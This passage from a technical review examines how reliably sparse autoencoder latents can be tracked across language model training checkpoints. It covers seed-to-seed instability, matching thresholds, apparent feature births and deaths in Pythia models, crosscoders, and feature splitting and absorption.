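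Unstable latents fired on 0.18 percent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 percent for stable ones. They also tended to respond to spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of the automatic descriptions of unstable latents and 11 percent of those for stable ones. Because unstable latents fire less often, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four of them for every stable one to compare their importance fairly. Removing the stable latents still damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more.

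They also compared types of SAE on the same layer:

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each latent) | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |

The most reproducible type also reconstructs the activations least accurately. As training grew from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share of TopK latents fell and then leveled off at about 8 percent, so longer training alone would not bring the noise floor to zero.

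### Different latents in the same subspace

An unstable latent can still reflect something real in the network. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the decoder directions of unstable latents occupy fewer dimensions than those of stable ones, and that the main dimensions in one SAE also describe the unstable latents of other SAEs well. The SAEs seem to cover the same region of activation space but divide it into different directions.

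A three-dimensional example shows how this makes matching fail. Suppose one SAE has the decoder directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has (2, −1, 2)/3, (2, 2, −1)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. The directions in each set are perpendicular and have length 1, and both sets span the same space. But the similarity between directions from different sets is always 2/3 or −1/3, so no pair reaches 0.7. A tracking study would record three disappearances and three births.

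Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data built from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. They let 80 features point in any direction and confined the other 20 to a single plane. SAEs found the 80 almost every time, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Crowding in a small subspace is therefore enough to cause instability, though Gerasimov and colleagues caution that it may not explain every unstable latent in a real model.

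### What instability does to a chain of matches

A feature lineage breaks as soon as one match fails, so the noise floor affects long chains more than single transitions. Suppose six SAEs are trained on one frozen network and matched in sequence, giving five transitions. If every latent has an independent 0.75 chance of finding a match at each transition, about 24 percent of chains survive (0.75⁵). If instead the same three quarters of latents always find a match and the rest never do, 75 percent survive. In both cases, an average of a quarter of the latents seem to vanish at each transition and as many seem to be born.

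GPT-2 lies between these cases. If the 52 percent of latents that are stable always return and the 10 percent that are unstable never do, the remaining 38 percent must return about 60 percent of the time on average to give the overall average of 0.75. If they all return at that rate, about 55 percent of lineages survive five transitions. If their rates are instead as spread out as the definitions allow, at 0.05 and 0.95, about 70 percent survive. This assumes that a latent's match is as likely to return as the latent itself was. On that assumption, 30 to 45 percent of lineages would break even in a network that never changed.

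Stecher and colleagues followed latents in Pythia-160M from step 1,000 to the end of training, also over five transitions. They divided the latents into quarters by how widely their firing was spread over the text. In the top quarter, 43 percent of lineages survived, and in the bottom quarter 0.6 percent, a 72-fold difference. But by the same arithmetic, if the match rate within each quarter is constant across transitions, these figures correspond to 84 percent and 36 percent per transition. That gap could be largely due to the SAEs, if they find widely firing latents more reliably.

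None of these rates carries over directly to another study, because they depend on the matching rule as well as on the network and the SAE. Paulo and Belrose's 42 percent comes from a stricter rule than Gerasimov and colleagues' 0.75. Gerasimov and colleagues required agreement only between decoder directions, and they found that raising the threshold lowered the stable share for every type of SAE. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) applies both kinds of rule to ordinary TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M. Less than 10 percent of latents had a decoder similarity above 0.7 with a latent in another run, and less than 2 percent were shared under the strict rule. Stecher and colleagues matched firing patterns with a threshold of 0.5, so their noise floor could be higher or lower than any of these.

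### Whether matched latents do the same thing

A match in a frozen network can also be false. Li's tests on image networks give some idea of how often this happens. Between 12 and 70 percent of matched pairs in those tests had nearly the same effect when ablated. Li called a match strong if its encoder and decoder similarities both exceeded 0.7, which is close to Paulo and Belrose's rule. Depending on the network and layer, between 59 and 89 percent of strong matches had nearly the same effect, while none of the weaker matches did. A strict rule therefore excludes many false matches but still admits some.

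Some latents pass this test more consistently than others, just as some reappear more consistently. In the setting where 70 percent of pairs passed, 24 percent of latents would pass in all four of the other SAEs if each result were independent (0.7⁴), but 58 percent did. In the setting where 12 percent of pairs passed, almost no latents would pass in all four if results were independent, but 8 percent did. So there seems to be a core of latents that different SAEs recover in both direction and effect, but its size varies greatly between layers.

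Li also tested whether several latents together could replace one that had no good match. Li fitted a weighted sum of all the other SAE's latents to what the missing latent adds to the activations. Among the weak matches, this rescued at most 11 pairs in any setting, out of 544 to 2,048. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that unstable latents are just different directions in a shared subspace, since a weighted sum can rebuild any direction in that subspace. But the sum may not rebuild the firing pattern, because two SAEs may share a subspace and still differ in which tokens activate each part of it. The two findings may also differ because Li studied image networks and Gerasimov and colleagues studied a language model.

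### Attempts to make SAEs more reproducible

A more reproducible SAE would lower the noise floor. Jedryszek and Crook added a small penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights. Among live latents, the share found in other runs rose from less than 2 percent to about 35 percent. But the penalty also left about 90 percent of the dictionary's latents dead, with 1,699 of 16,384 still live in one configuration. The number of shared latents therefore rose only from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with a smaller dictionary would do much the same, but they did not test this.

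Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several SAEs from separate runs, removed near-duplicates, kept those that reappeared most often and trained the resulting dictionary briefly. It reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. During that training, some latents drifted towards directions that reappear less often, which suggests that these directions are useful for reconstruction. The drawback for tracking is the extra compute, since every checkpoint would need several SAEs.

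In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) trace part of the problem to the encoder. An ordinary encoder estimates all latent values in one step, and errors in those estimates affect how the decoder directions develop. Their method, ConSDL, has no encoder. For each activation vector, it searches for the best sparse combination of the current decoder directions, re-estimates the chosen values without the sparsity penalty, and only then updates the directions. It also penalizes latents that fire together and point in nearly the same direction.

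Choi and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2, Pythia-160M and two image networks. Matched latents from different seeds had an average decoder similarity of 0.84, and the average correlation between their values was 0.78. These figures are 18 and 36 percent above the averages for six types of SAE, but only 2 and 13 percent above the best type on each measure. The search slows training, and they have not tested the method on models with billions of parameters.

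Their experiments also show that duplicate latents can inflate a consistency score. Without the extra penalty, the method scored 0.84 instead of 0.81 on Pythia-160M, but 3,191 of its 12,288 latents were near-duplicates. Having many copies in a dictionary gives more chances of a close match. A tracking study should therefore remove duplicates before reporting how many latents persist.

### Why the earliest checkpoints are hardest

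The noise floor probably changes during training. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of those models with random weights, including the untrained checkpoint at step 0. A language model wrote a description of each sampled latent, and they measured how well the description predicted where the latent fired. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the scores for random and trained networks were similar. Only a control in which each occurrence of a word received a new random vector scored near chance.

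The latents did differ between random and trained networks. In random networks, most latents at every layer responded to one or a few tokens, like the token-level features that Xu and colleagues found before training. In trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. Heap and colleagues suggest that text already has a sparse structure, because any given word is rare, and that random weights largely preserve this structure.

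These easily described latents are also poorly reproducible. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply and unstable latents dominated over a wide range of thresholds, although the automatic descriptions could still score well. One possible reason is that GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens and each SAE had 16,384 latents, so two SAEs could represent different single tokens.

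This biases any record that starts near step 0. If SAEs agree poorly on an untrained network and well on a trained one, many features will seem to appear and disappear early in training and few later on, even if the network changes at a steady rate. Real networks do change quickly at first, as measurements that don't rely on matching also indicate. But we can't tell from a matched record how large this early change is without knowing the noise floor at the same checkpoints.

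### The control a tracking study needs

The remedy is to train at least two SAEs from different seeds at every checkpoint and match them using the same rule, threshold and text sample that the study uses between checkpoints. Stecher and colleagues trained 28 SAEs for each model, at four layers and seven checkpoints, so this control would need 28 more. Their checks include a replication with independently initialized SAEs. It would be most useful to compare survival rates like those above with each quarter's rematch rate between SAEs trained at the same checkpoint.

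The study should report these rates separately for common and rare latents. This invented example shows why:

| Latents | Matched at the same checkpoint | Matched at the next checkpoint | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common | 90% | 72% | 0.80 |
| Rare | 40% | 38% | 0.95 |

By a rough estimate, common features changed more than rare ones between checkpoints, even though 62 percent of rare latents lose their match and only 28 percent of common ones do. Most rare latents would have lost their match even if the network had not changed. To estimate the share of features that the network kept, divide the match rate between checkpoints by the match rate between SAEs trained on the same checkpoint. This assumes that an SAE is equally likely to find a surviving feature at either checkpoint, so if the same-checkpoint rate differs between the two, the calculation should use the rates from both.

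Paulo and Belrose found that the rarest latents were the least likely to have counterparts, but also that many unmatched latents fired more often than the latents found in every SAE. A cutoff that removes rare latents, like the 0.5 percent one Stecher and colleagues used, may therefore lower the noise floor without making it negligible.

Methods with a permanent index need a similar control. For SAE-Track, one could use the same checkpoint at every stage of the chain. Any change in a latent's meaning would then come from the SAE's training alone.

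### Studying the population instead

Some questions about training don't require following individual latents. For example, two SAEs may have different latents for place names but the same number of them. In *How LLMs Learn*, Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025) studied a model with 1.8 billion parameters, trained mainly on English and Japanese. They trained a separate SAE with 32,768 latents at each of six checkpoints, from step 10 to the last step, 988,240, and compared the kinds of latent at each one.

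Up to 50 of the texts that most strongly activated each latent were collected. A latent counted as English or Japanese if at least 90 percent of its texts were in that language, and as mixed otherwise. Early in training, most latents were mixed and responded to apparently unrelated fragments. By the middle of training, more were specific to one language, such as one for the English word "known" and one for the Japanese word for equipment. Later the mixed share rose again, but now the mixed latents connected the two languages, such as one that responded to passages in either language that define a term.

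Inaba and colleagues also sorted the first 100 latents at each checkpoint by hand. Latents for single tokens became more common up to the middle of training, then latents for synonyms and related meanings did, while the uninterpretable share fell steadily. The researchers conclude that the model learned each language separately before connecting them, and learned words before concepts. Xu and colleagues also found that words came before concepts when they carried one dictionary through training. In the study by Inaba and colleagues, matching or inherited weights can't explain this order.

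The shares for the hand-sorted categories come from 100 latents, so a share of 30 percent has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, and only large shifts are reliable. The language shares cover the whole dictionary, but Inaba and colleagues trained only one SAE per checkpoint, so the variation between seeds is unknown. It is probably much smaller for shares than for individual latents, and could be measured by training a second SAE with a different seed at each checkpoint.

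Inaba and colleagues' uninterpretable early latents also seem to conflict with the single-token latents that Heap and colleagues found in untrained networks. This may be because the studies used different models and judged latents differently, or because the first training steps disrupt structure present at the start. Inaba and colleagues' earliest checkpoints are steps 10 and 100, and in crosscoders trained on Pythia, the features of the untrained network weaken sharply around step 128 before they recover.

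Other summaries of a whole dictionary can serve the same purpose. *Learning to Read Out* rejects matching separately trained SAEs as error-prone, and reports the step at which the median latent's decoder norm peaks. Suvorikova and colleagues define a transport cost that measures the difference between two dictionaries as a single number. A researcher could compare that number between checkpoints with the number between seeds.

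The share of single-token latents can stay stable however many individual latents change, though. If 1,000 single-token latents broadened to represent concepts while the network formed 1,000 new ones for other tokens, the number of single-token latents would not change. The later rise in concept latents also doesn't show whether they developed from the earlier token latents or formed separately. Only a record of individual features could address that.

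## Births and disappearances

Stecher and colleagues provide the most explicit record of individual features, tracking when each one appears, how long it lasts and when it disappears. They conclude that about 50 features in each of two Pythia models form very early, last to the end of training and account for an unusually large share of the model's computation. In their data, many different events can look like the disappearance of a feature.

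### Design and definitions

The study covers Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M at steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000. At each checkpoint, Stecher and colleagues trained separate SAEs on the residual stream at layers 2, 5, 8 and 11 of the smaller model and layers 4, 11, 17 and 23 of the larger one. Layers are numbered from 0, so 11 and 23 are the last in their models. Each SAE has 64 latents per activation dimension and keeps 32 latents active per token. They matched latents one to one by firing pattern, with a threshold of 0.5, and call a latent alive if it fires at least 100 times in 20,000 sample tokens. A disappearance counts as a death. A persistent carrier is a lineage that is stable, meaning matched between neighboring checkpoints, in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0.

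They also rank latents by how many others each one contains. One latent contains another if it fires on a large share of the other's tokens. A latent that contains at least ten others is a root, and one that contains none is a leaf.

These cutoffs turn gradual changes into discrete events. For example, if a latent that fired on 400 sample tokens narrows to 100 of them, the correlation between its earlier and later versions is 0.496. This is just under the threshold, so the record shows one death and one birth.

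### Early births

Stecher and colleagues report that births per training step fell about 40-fold after the first 1,000 steps and another 10-fold over the rest of training. Part of this fall comes from the lengthening gaps between checkpoints. The first gap is 1,000 steps, the second is 9,000, and the last four average 33,250. If every gap had the same number of births, the rate per step would still fall 9-fold and then another 3.7-fold. Separately trained SAEs produce some false births in every gap, whatever its length, so noise alone would give a falling rate. After allowing for gap length, the fall is closer to 4-fold and then 3-fold.

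Their published event counts are also hard to convert into numbers of features. For Pythia-160M they list 1,288,000 births in the first 1,000 steps, 154,000 in the next 9,000 and 91,000 in the remaining 133,000. Each birth is a latent-token pair, so one new latent that fires on 2,000 tokens adds as much to the count as 20 new latents that fire on 100 tokens each.

Crosscoders give better evidence for an early burst than the separately trained SAEs, which have no checkpoints between steps 0 and 1,000 and so can't show when in that gap a feature formed. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge and colleagues used about ten checkpoints from within the first 1,000 steps and found that most emergent features began to form around step 1,000.

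### Which latents survive

In Pythia-160M, 43 percent of widely firing latents survived, compared with 0.6 percent of narrowly firing ones. In Pythia-410M, the rates were 38 and 0.4 percent.

The minimum of 100 tokens contributes to this difference. At the end of Pythia-410M's training, the median leaf fired on about 180 of the 20,000 tokens and the median root on about 960. If both fired half as often at the next checkpoint, the leaf would fall below the minimum and count as dead, but the root would stay well above it.

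*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) has the best test of whether SAEs simply find widely firing latents more reliably. It compares SAEs trained with different seeds on the same checkpoints. A latent counted as stable if both of the other SAEs had a latent with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7, and as unstable if neither did. Given one stable and one unstable latent from Pythia-70M, picking the one that fired more often identified the stable one only 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This is some evidence that the survival gap is not just noise. But these SAEs were trained on a billion tokens, and firing frequency probably matters much more for SAEs trained on very little text.

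### Fifty carriers, or several hundred

The study found 51 persistent carriers in Pythia-160M, 37 of which were already present at step 1,000, and 49 in Pythia-410M, 29 of which were present by then. At that step, the smaller model's prediction loss was still above 5 nats, compared with about 2.9 at the end of training. Each extra nat means that the probability the model gives to the correct token is lower by a factor of about 2.7 on average. Stecher and colleagues take the early appearance of these features as a sign that they are established long before the model can predict well.

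The definition of a carrier makes some of this pattern unavoidable. A lineage can't last for four of the six checkpoints unless it starts by step 40,000, so no feature born in the last 70 percent of training can be a carrier. Stecher and colleagues also note that the pattern is stronger under stricter thresholds. Of the 43 lineages that lasted at least five checkpoints, 86 percent were present at step 1,000, as were all 37 that lasted six. But step 1,000 is one of the six checkpoints, so the figure for those 37 had to be 100 percent.

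The count has a larger problem. Pythia-160M had 3,198 living latents at step 1,000, so the top quarter contained about 800. If 43 percent of them lasted to the end, at least 344 lineages ran through all six checkpoints, yet the study lists only 37. The study probably applied an additional filter. A note to one of its tables describes the carriers as also being roots with a decoder direction that sharpened steadily. All the carriers also seem to last to the final checkpoint, although the written definition would include a lineage that ran from step 1,000 to step 80,000 and then ended. So 51 is the size of a selected group, and the number of persistent lineages is several times larger.

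### Removing the carriers

To test whether the carriers matter, Stecher and colleagues ablated all of them at once, across all four layers, and measured how much the model's prediction loss rose. They did the same for two comparison groups of about the same size: roots that had lasted for fewer than four checkpoints, and leaves chosen to fire about as often. The table gives the increase in nats, with 95 percent intervals:

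| Latents removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Persistent carriers | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Non-persistent roots | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Leaves | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

In Pythia-410M, removing the carriers clearly did the most damage. In Pythia-160M, the intervals for carriers and non-persistent roots overlap widely, so these figures are weak evidence that persistence itself matters there. Stecher and colleagues describe the carriers' effect as about 91 times that of the leaves, but this ratio is meaningless because the leaves' effect is indistinguishable from zero. The intervals also reflect only variation among 32 pieces of text, not variation from retraining the SAEs. However, the study reports that the gap between carriers and non-persistent roots in Pythia-410M reappeared in every replication.

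The results for leaves differ between the two models. In Pythia-410M, removing leaves hurt performance more than removing non-persistent roots, so a latent's place in the hierarchy doesn't predict its importance. The leaves fired about as often as the carriers, and removing them did nearly half as much harm as removing the carriers, which suggests that firing frequency accounts for a good part of the carriers' effect.

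For Pythia-160M, Stecher and colleagues also split the carriers by how well a language model could describe them. Removing the 32 with clear descriptions, such as latents for discourse markers and word endings, raised the loss by 0.001 nats (−0.31 to 0.17). Removing the other 19 raised it by 0.91 (0.06 to 2.55). Many of these 19 respond to fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters, to HTML separators or to the symbol that replaces unreadable text. Stecher and colleagues argue that their result holds even without this group, but no measurable effect remains once it is excluded. The experiment supports the claim that a few latents for byte-level details of text matter a great deal to this SAE's reconstruction of Pythia-160M, but not the claim that the rest of the model depends on a framework of early, meaningful concepts.

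### Whether function settles before direction

The carriers' firing patterns settled long before their decoder directions did. From this, Stecher and colleagues conclude that training first fixes what a feature responds to, and that most of training is then spent adjusting how the feature affects the output.

Selecting lineages for stable firing patterns partly guarantees that their function settles early. If carriers also had to show steady sharpening of the decoder direction, the selection also partly guarantees that their directions settle late. A fairer test would also select lineages by decoder similarity, after correcting for any rotation of the whole activation space, and check whether firing patterns still settle first.

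Stecher and colleagues tested the importance of direction separately by giving each carrier in the final SAE its decoder direction from step 1,000 and leaving everything else unchanged. This raised the loss by 0.96 nats in Pythia-160M and 0.61 in Pythia-410M, slightly more than removing the carriers did. They infer that most of the carriers' importance comes from how their directions were adjusted after step 1,000. But if the whole space had rotated since then, each old direction would add a vector unrelated to the feature, and the loss would rise even if the network had not refined the feature.

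### The missing control

The study reports no rematch rate between SAEs trained on the same checkpoint, so its noise floor is unknown. The number of carriers varied by at most 12 percent in replications with other random seeds, but two runs could each find 51 carriers and have few in common.

The noise could be considerable because each SAE was trained on so little text, at most 256,000 tokens, or only 128,000 according to a later passage in the study. Even with 256,000 tokens, each of the 49,152 latents in a Pythia-160M SAE would have fired only about 167 times on average during training. In a test by Ghosh and colleagues on layer 6 of the same model, 7.8 percent of the latents in a BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million tokens had a counterpart in a reference SAE trained on 500 million, with encoder and decoder similarity both above 0.5. With 50 million tokens, the share was 38.1 percent.

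Lim and colleagues found a similar dependence on the amount of text when they compared seeds. Of the latents they could classify as stable or unstable in Pythia-70M, 15 percent were stable after 50 million tokens and 76 percent after a billion. In Pythia-160M, 67 percent of all latents were stable after a billion tokens. The matches in Pythia-70M were good, with a median firing correlation of 0.90 between matched latents and almost none between a latent and its second-best candidate. All their SAEs were trained on the text in the same order, which probably made matching easier.

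These percentages cover many rare latents, whereas Stecher and colleagues kept only about the most common 2 percent of each dictionary, which an SAE probably learns first. The true rematch rate in their study could therefore be much higher than 7.8 percent. One could also estimate which latents are likely to be unstable without training a second set of SAEs. Lim and colleagues predicted stability fairly well from six statistics of a single SAE. The best predictor was how close a latent's direction lies to its ten nearest neighbors, with closer latents being more stable. A predictor fitted on Pythia-70M worked almost as well on the two larger Pythia models, though nobody has tested it on SAEs with as little training as these.

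### A mass disappearance at layer 11

The largest recorded disappearance was in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where the number of living latents fell from 612 to 39 between steps 80,000 and 120,000, and to 37 by the end. (Elsewhere, Stecher and colleagues give the starting number as about 426.) This drop accounts for 70 percent of the model's net loss of latents over that period. None of the carriers come from this layer.

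The activations themselves changed sharply at the same time, as measurements made without any SAE show:

| Layer 11 of Pythia-160M | Step 80,000 | Step 120,000 | Step 143,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average length of activation vectors | 62 | 99 | 108 |
| Largest single entry | 108 | 15.3 | 15.0 |
| Effective rank | 84 | 28 | 13 |
| Living latents | 612 | 39 | 37 |

Effective rank measures how many directions the activations use. A value of 13 means their variance is as concentrated as if it were spread evenly over 13 of 768 directions. At the other three layers, activation vectors became shorter over this period and effective rank changed much less.

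Low rank alone can't explain the failure, because layer 11 of Pythia-410M reached an effective rank of 6 and its SAE still worked. Stecher and colleagues attribute the failure to a combination of changes: the few very large entries disappeared, the rank fell, and most of the remaining variance moved into directions that strongly affect the unembedding matrix's output. Most of the SAE's latents pointed in other directions, and the same few fired on nearly every token. Training the SAE on ten times as much text gave 38 living latents instead of 37, so a lack of text is probably not the cause, although even the larger amount, 1.28 million tokens, is small.

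Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) appear to have described the same event earlier, in *Why do small language models underperform?* They found that the last-layer activations of Pythia models with 160 million parameters or fewer suddenly come to point in similar directions late in training. They attribute this to the unembedding matrix. A matrix with fewer than about 1,000 dimensions can't express all the ways next-token probabilities vary, and small models end up with a degenerate solution. Pythia-410M, whose activations have 1,024 dimensions, did not show the same change in its last layer.

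The two groups disagree about whether the event affects behavior. Stecher and colleagues say that validation loss fell throughout and that the change appears only in their measurements of the layer. Godey and colleagues found that the smaller models lost performance at about the same time as their activations changed. Between its best checkpoint and its last, Pythia-160M's accuracy fell from 40.3 to 38.0 percent on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and from 79.6 to 73.4 percent on a set of science questions. The evidence from Godey and colleagues that the event is real and harmful is stronger, since it covers several benchmarks and model sizes as well as loss on text from the Pile.

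Most of the missing latents are evidence that this kind of SAE stopped working on the last layer's activations, not that the layer lost more than 90 percent of its features. The model kept most of its accuracy, and it computes its next-token prediction from those activations alone, so the information it used must still have been there. Yet replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction gave worse predictions than replacing them with the layer's average activation.

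### Why crosscoders find more persistence

Pythia-160M had 2,408 living latents at the end of training, and only 51 of them, about 2 percent, belonged to carriers. A crosscoder that Ge and colleagues trained on a middle layer of the same model suggests the opposite, with most emergent features present at more than 60 percent of checkpoints. Much of this difference comes from what each study counted and how it counted.

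The selection of carriers explains a large part of this. At least about 350 lineages lasted from step 1,000 to the end, and at most about 1,040 did if the middle two quarters of latents survived no better than the top quarter. Almost none of these can come from layer 11, so the other three layers kept between 14 and 42 percent of their 2,440 latents.

Noise could explain most of the remaining disappearances. Over five transitions, those survival rates correspond to an average match rate of 68 to 84 percent per transition. Rates are similar for SAEs trained on unchanged networks. Lim and colleagues found that 67 percent of latents were stable in their Pythia-160M test, and *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports an average reappearance rate of about 75 percent. The comparison is rough because the matching rules differ, but outside layer 11, the total number of disappearances after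 step 1,000 is no higher than one might find if the network had not changed.

The crosscoder errs in the other direction, because each latent keeps the same firing pattern across all checkpoints and so can't lose its match. It also has no clear point at which a latent is absent, since inactive latents keep small positive norms instead of reaching zero, and the cutoff of 0.3 determines which of them count as present. Many of its latents also fire too rarely to pass the 0.5 percent minimum, but it isn't clear which way this affects the comparison.

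Crosscoders can also make a feature seem to disappear when the network still represents it. Ge and colleagues describe three latents that all fire on long passages of repeated text. Each is present during a different part of training, and appears and vanishes abruptly. After step 2,000, nearly every checkpoint has exactly one latent for this concept, so the network seems to have represented repetition throughout while the crosscoder's latent for it changed. The number of such latents grew with dictionary size. Ge and colleagues found these changes mainly among latents that fire often, and suggest that small shifts in a feature's firing pattern cause them.

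### What an absence can mean

A missing latent is the starting point for an investigation, because the feature may have changed in several ways or not at all. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, offer a useful set of distinctions. They study how networks forget an old task while learning a new one, using small artificial models and an image network, but the geometry is the same. A feature's vector φᵢ can rotate or change length. Both can affect its allocated capacity, which measures how much of the activation space the feature has to itself:

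Cᵢ = (φᵢ · φᵢ)² / Σⱼ (φᵢ · φⱼ)²

The sum runs over all features, including i. Suppose two features have perpendicular vectors of length 1. Each has a capacity of 1, so later layers can read it without interference. If one vector rotates until their cosine similarity is 0.6, both capacities fall to 1/(1 + 0.36), or 0.74. If that vector also shrinks to half its length, its own capacity falls to 0.0625/(0.0625 + 0.09), or 0.41. If the vectors had stayed perpendicular, halving the length would have left the capacity at 1. A feature vanishes from the layer only when its vector's length reaches zero.

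Masip and colleagues distinguish all of this from readout misalignment, in which the feature is still present but later layers no longer read it correctly, for example because its vector rotated and those layers did not adjust. If the feature kept its full capacity, adjusting the later layers would restore the correct readout.

The tracking methods record these cases differently:

| What happened | Separate SAEs, matched by firing pattern | Crosscoder | How to check |
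| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The feature vanished | Death | Norm falls to near zero | A probe can no longer find it |
| It became weaker | May count as death | Norm falls, perhaps below the cutoff | A probe finds it, with more errors |
| It rotated | Match continues | Direction changes, norm need not | Compare firing patterns |
| It fires on fewer tokens | May count as death and birth | Another latent may take over | Lower the cutoffs and look for overlap |
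| Later layers stopped reading it | Match continues | Norm need not change | Compare the effect of ablation at both checkpoints |
| Nothing | May count as death | Another latent may take over | Train again with a different seed |

Matching features by decoder direction instead would change the second column, because a rotated feature would then count as dead. Suvorikova and colleagues proved that the two kinds of similarity can disagree completely, so whether a feature has died always depends on the measure used.

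Weakening is especially easy to mistake for disappearance in a TopK SAE. If the SAE keeps only the 32 largest latent values per token, a latent that falls from 30th to 33rd goes from active to exactly zero. A small drop in a feature's strength, or a small rise in the strength of three others, can therefore turn off its latent on many tokens at once.

The most direct check is to train a probe on the later checkpoint's activations to recognize the tokens on which the missing latent used to fire. Ge and colleagues used such probes to validate decoder norms. If the probe succeeds, the information is still present, but the network may not use it. For a latent that responded to a single word, the probe would almost always succeed, because the residual stream usually retains the identity of the current token. Running the same probe on the untrained network, at step 0, gives a baseline. If the probe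 does no better at the later checkpoint than at step 0, the information may be only what random weights preserve, and whatever training had added for that feature may be gone.

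## Splits and merges

When a tracking study reports that a feature has split, any of three different things may have happened:

- **Dictionary split:** one dictionary uses several latents where another uses a single one. The network may be exactly the same in both cases.
- **Handover:** a crosscoder represents one lasting concept with different latents in different periods of training.
- **Differentiation:** the network comes to distinguish cases that it had treated alike.

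Differentiation is what most readers would take "split" to mean, but it is also the hardest of the three to establish.

### Larger dictionaries divide latents

In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents. One latent in the smallest SAE responds to days of the week. The SAE with 49,152 latents has separate latents for individual days, plus a few that respond to several days. The direction of the smallest SAE's latent is close to the average of the single-day directions. GPT-2 was the same throughout, so this split doesn't reflect a change in the network.

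Bussmann and Leask called a latent in a larger SAE the child of one in a smaller SAE if their decoder similarity exceeded 0.7. About 65 percent of latents in the larger SAEs resembled one in the smaller SAE, and the rest were new. To check the threshold, they added latents from the 1,536-latent SAE to the 768-latent one, one at a time. Of the 657 latents without a parent, 628 reduced the reconstruction error. Of the 879 with a parent, 598 increased it, because the smaller SAE already represented the same information.

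They describe the threshold as somewhat arbitrary, and it can miss some splits. Suppose a latent splits into n children with perpendicular directions, and its own direction is their average. Its cosine similarity to each child is then 1/√n, which is 0.71 for two children and 0.58 for three. A threshold of 0.7 would just detect the split into two but miss the split into three. It would link the weekday latent to all seven days only if the day directions had a cosine similarity of at least about 0.4 with one another.

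Keeping the dictionary size fixed across checkpoints doesn't rule out dictionary splits. If the SAE at a later checkpoint needs fewer latents for one subject, it can use the spare ones to divide another more finely. The usual training objectives do little to prevent this. *C²R* (2026) points out that they assess sparsity one token at a time. Suppose a latent fires with strength 1 on 100 tokens. If two latents each fire with strength 1 on a different half of those tokens, the total penalty is still 100, and they fill the same number of places in a TopK SAE. *C²R* adds a penalty on the L2 norm of each latent's activations across a batch. This penalty is √100 = 10 for the single latent and 2√50 ≈ 14.1 for the two halves, so it favors the single latent.

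Chance also affects which latents split. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) studies SAEs whose latents come in small groups, so that one group can represent a feature with several dimensions. On artificial data, the features that were split between two groups varied with the random seed. Splitting occurred at every dictionary size tested, even when there were only as many groups as features. Once each of two groups covers examples that the other misses, removing either would make the reconstruction worse, so training keeps both.

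In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) used artificial data with 256 known features and counted a feature as split if two latents pointed almost exactly along it. Splits occurred in 5 of 20 runs with 512 latents and in none of 180 runs with 256. But the SAEs rarely found the true features, and no run recovered all of them, although reconstruction was nearly perfect. The experiment is therefore better evidence that an SAE can reconstruct data well with a wrong dictionary than that small dictionaries avoid splits.

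### Absorption

In a clean split, several narrow latents replace a broad one. They fire on sets of tokens that barely overlap and that together cover the tokens on which the broad latent fired. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) distinguishes this from feature absorption, in which the broad latent survives but stops firing on some of the cases it should cover.

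Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a clear example in an SAE trained on layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. Latent 6510 fires on tokens that start with S, but not on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to forms of the word "short", fires instead. Its direction has a cosine of 0.12 with a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds roughly as much of the "starts with S" direction to the activations. Ablating latent 1085 greatly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter of "short". When Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction before ablating it, the ablation had no significant effect. The network still represented the fact that "short" starts with S, but the SAE encoded it in latent 1085 instead of latent 6510.

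They reproduced the effect with four artificial features that have perpendicular directions and strength 1. Feature A fires on 25 percent of inputs and the others on 5 percent each. When all four fired independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly. When feature B fired only on inputs where A also fired, the SAE learned one latent for A without B and another for the two together.

Absorption occurs because it lowers the sparsity penalty without changing the reconstruction. With separate latents for A and B, the average penalty per input is (0.25 + 0.05)λ = 0.30λ. With absorption, the A latent fires on only 20 percent of inputs, and a combined latent with direction (A + B)/√2 fires with strength √2 on 5 percent, so the penalty falls to (0.20 + 0.07)λ = 0.27λ.

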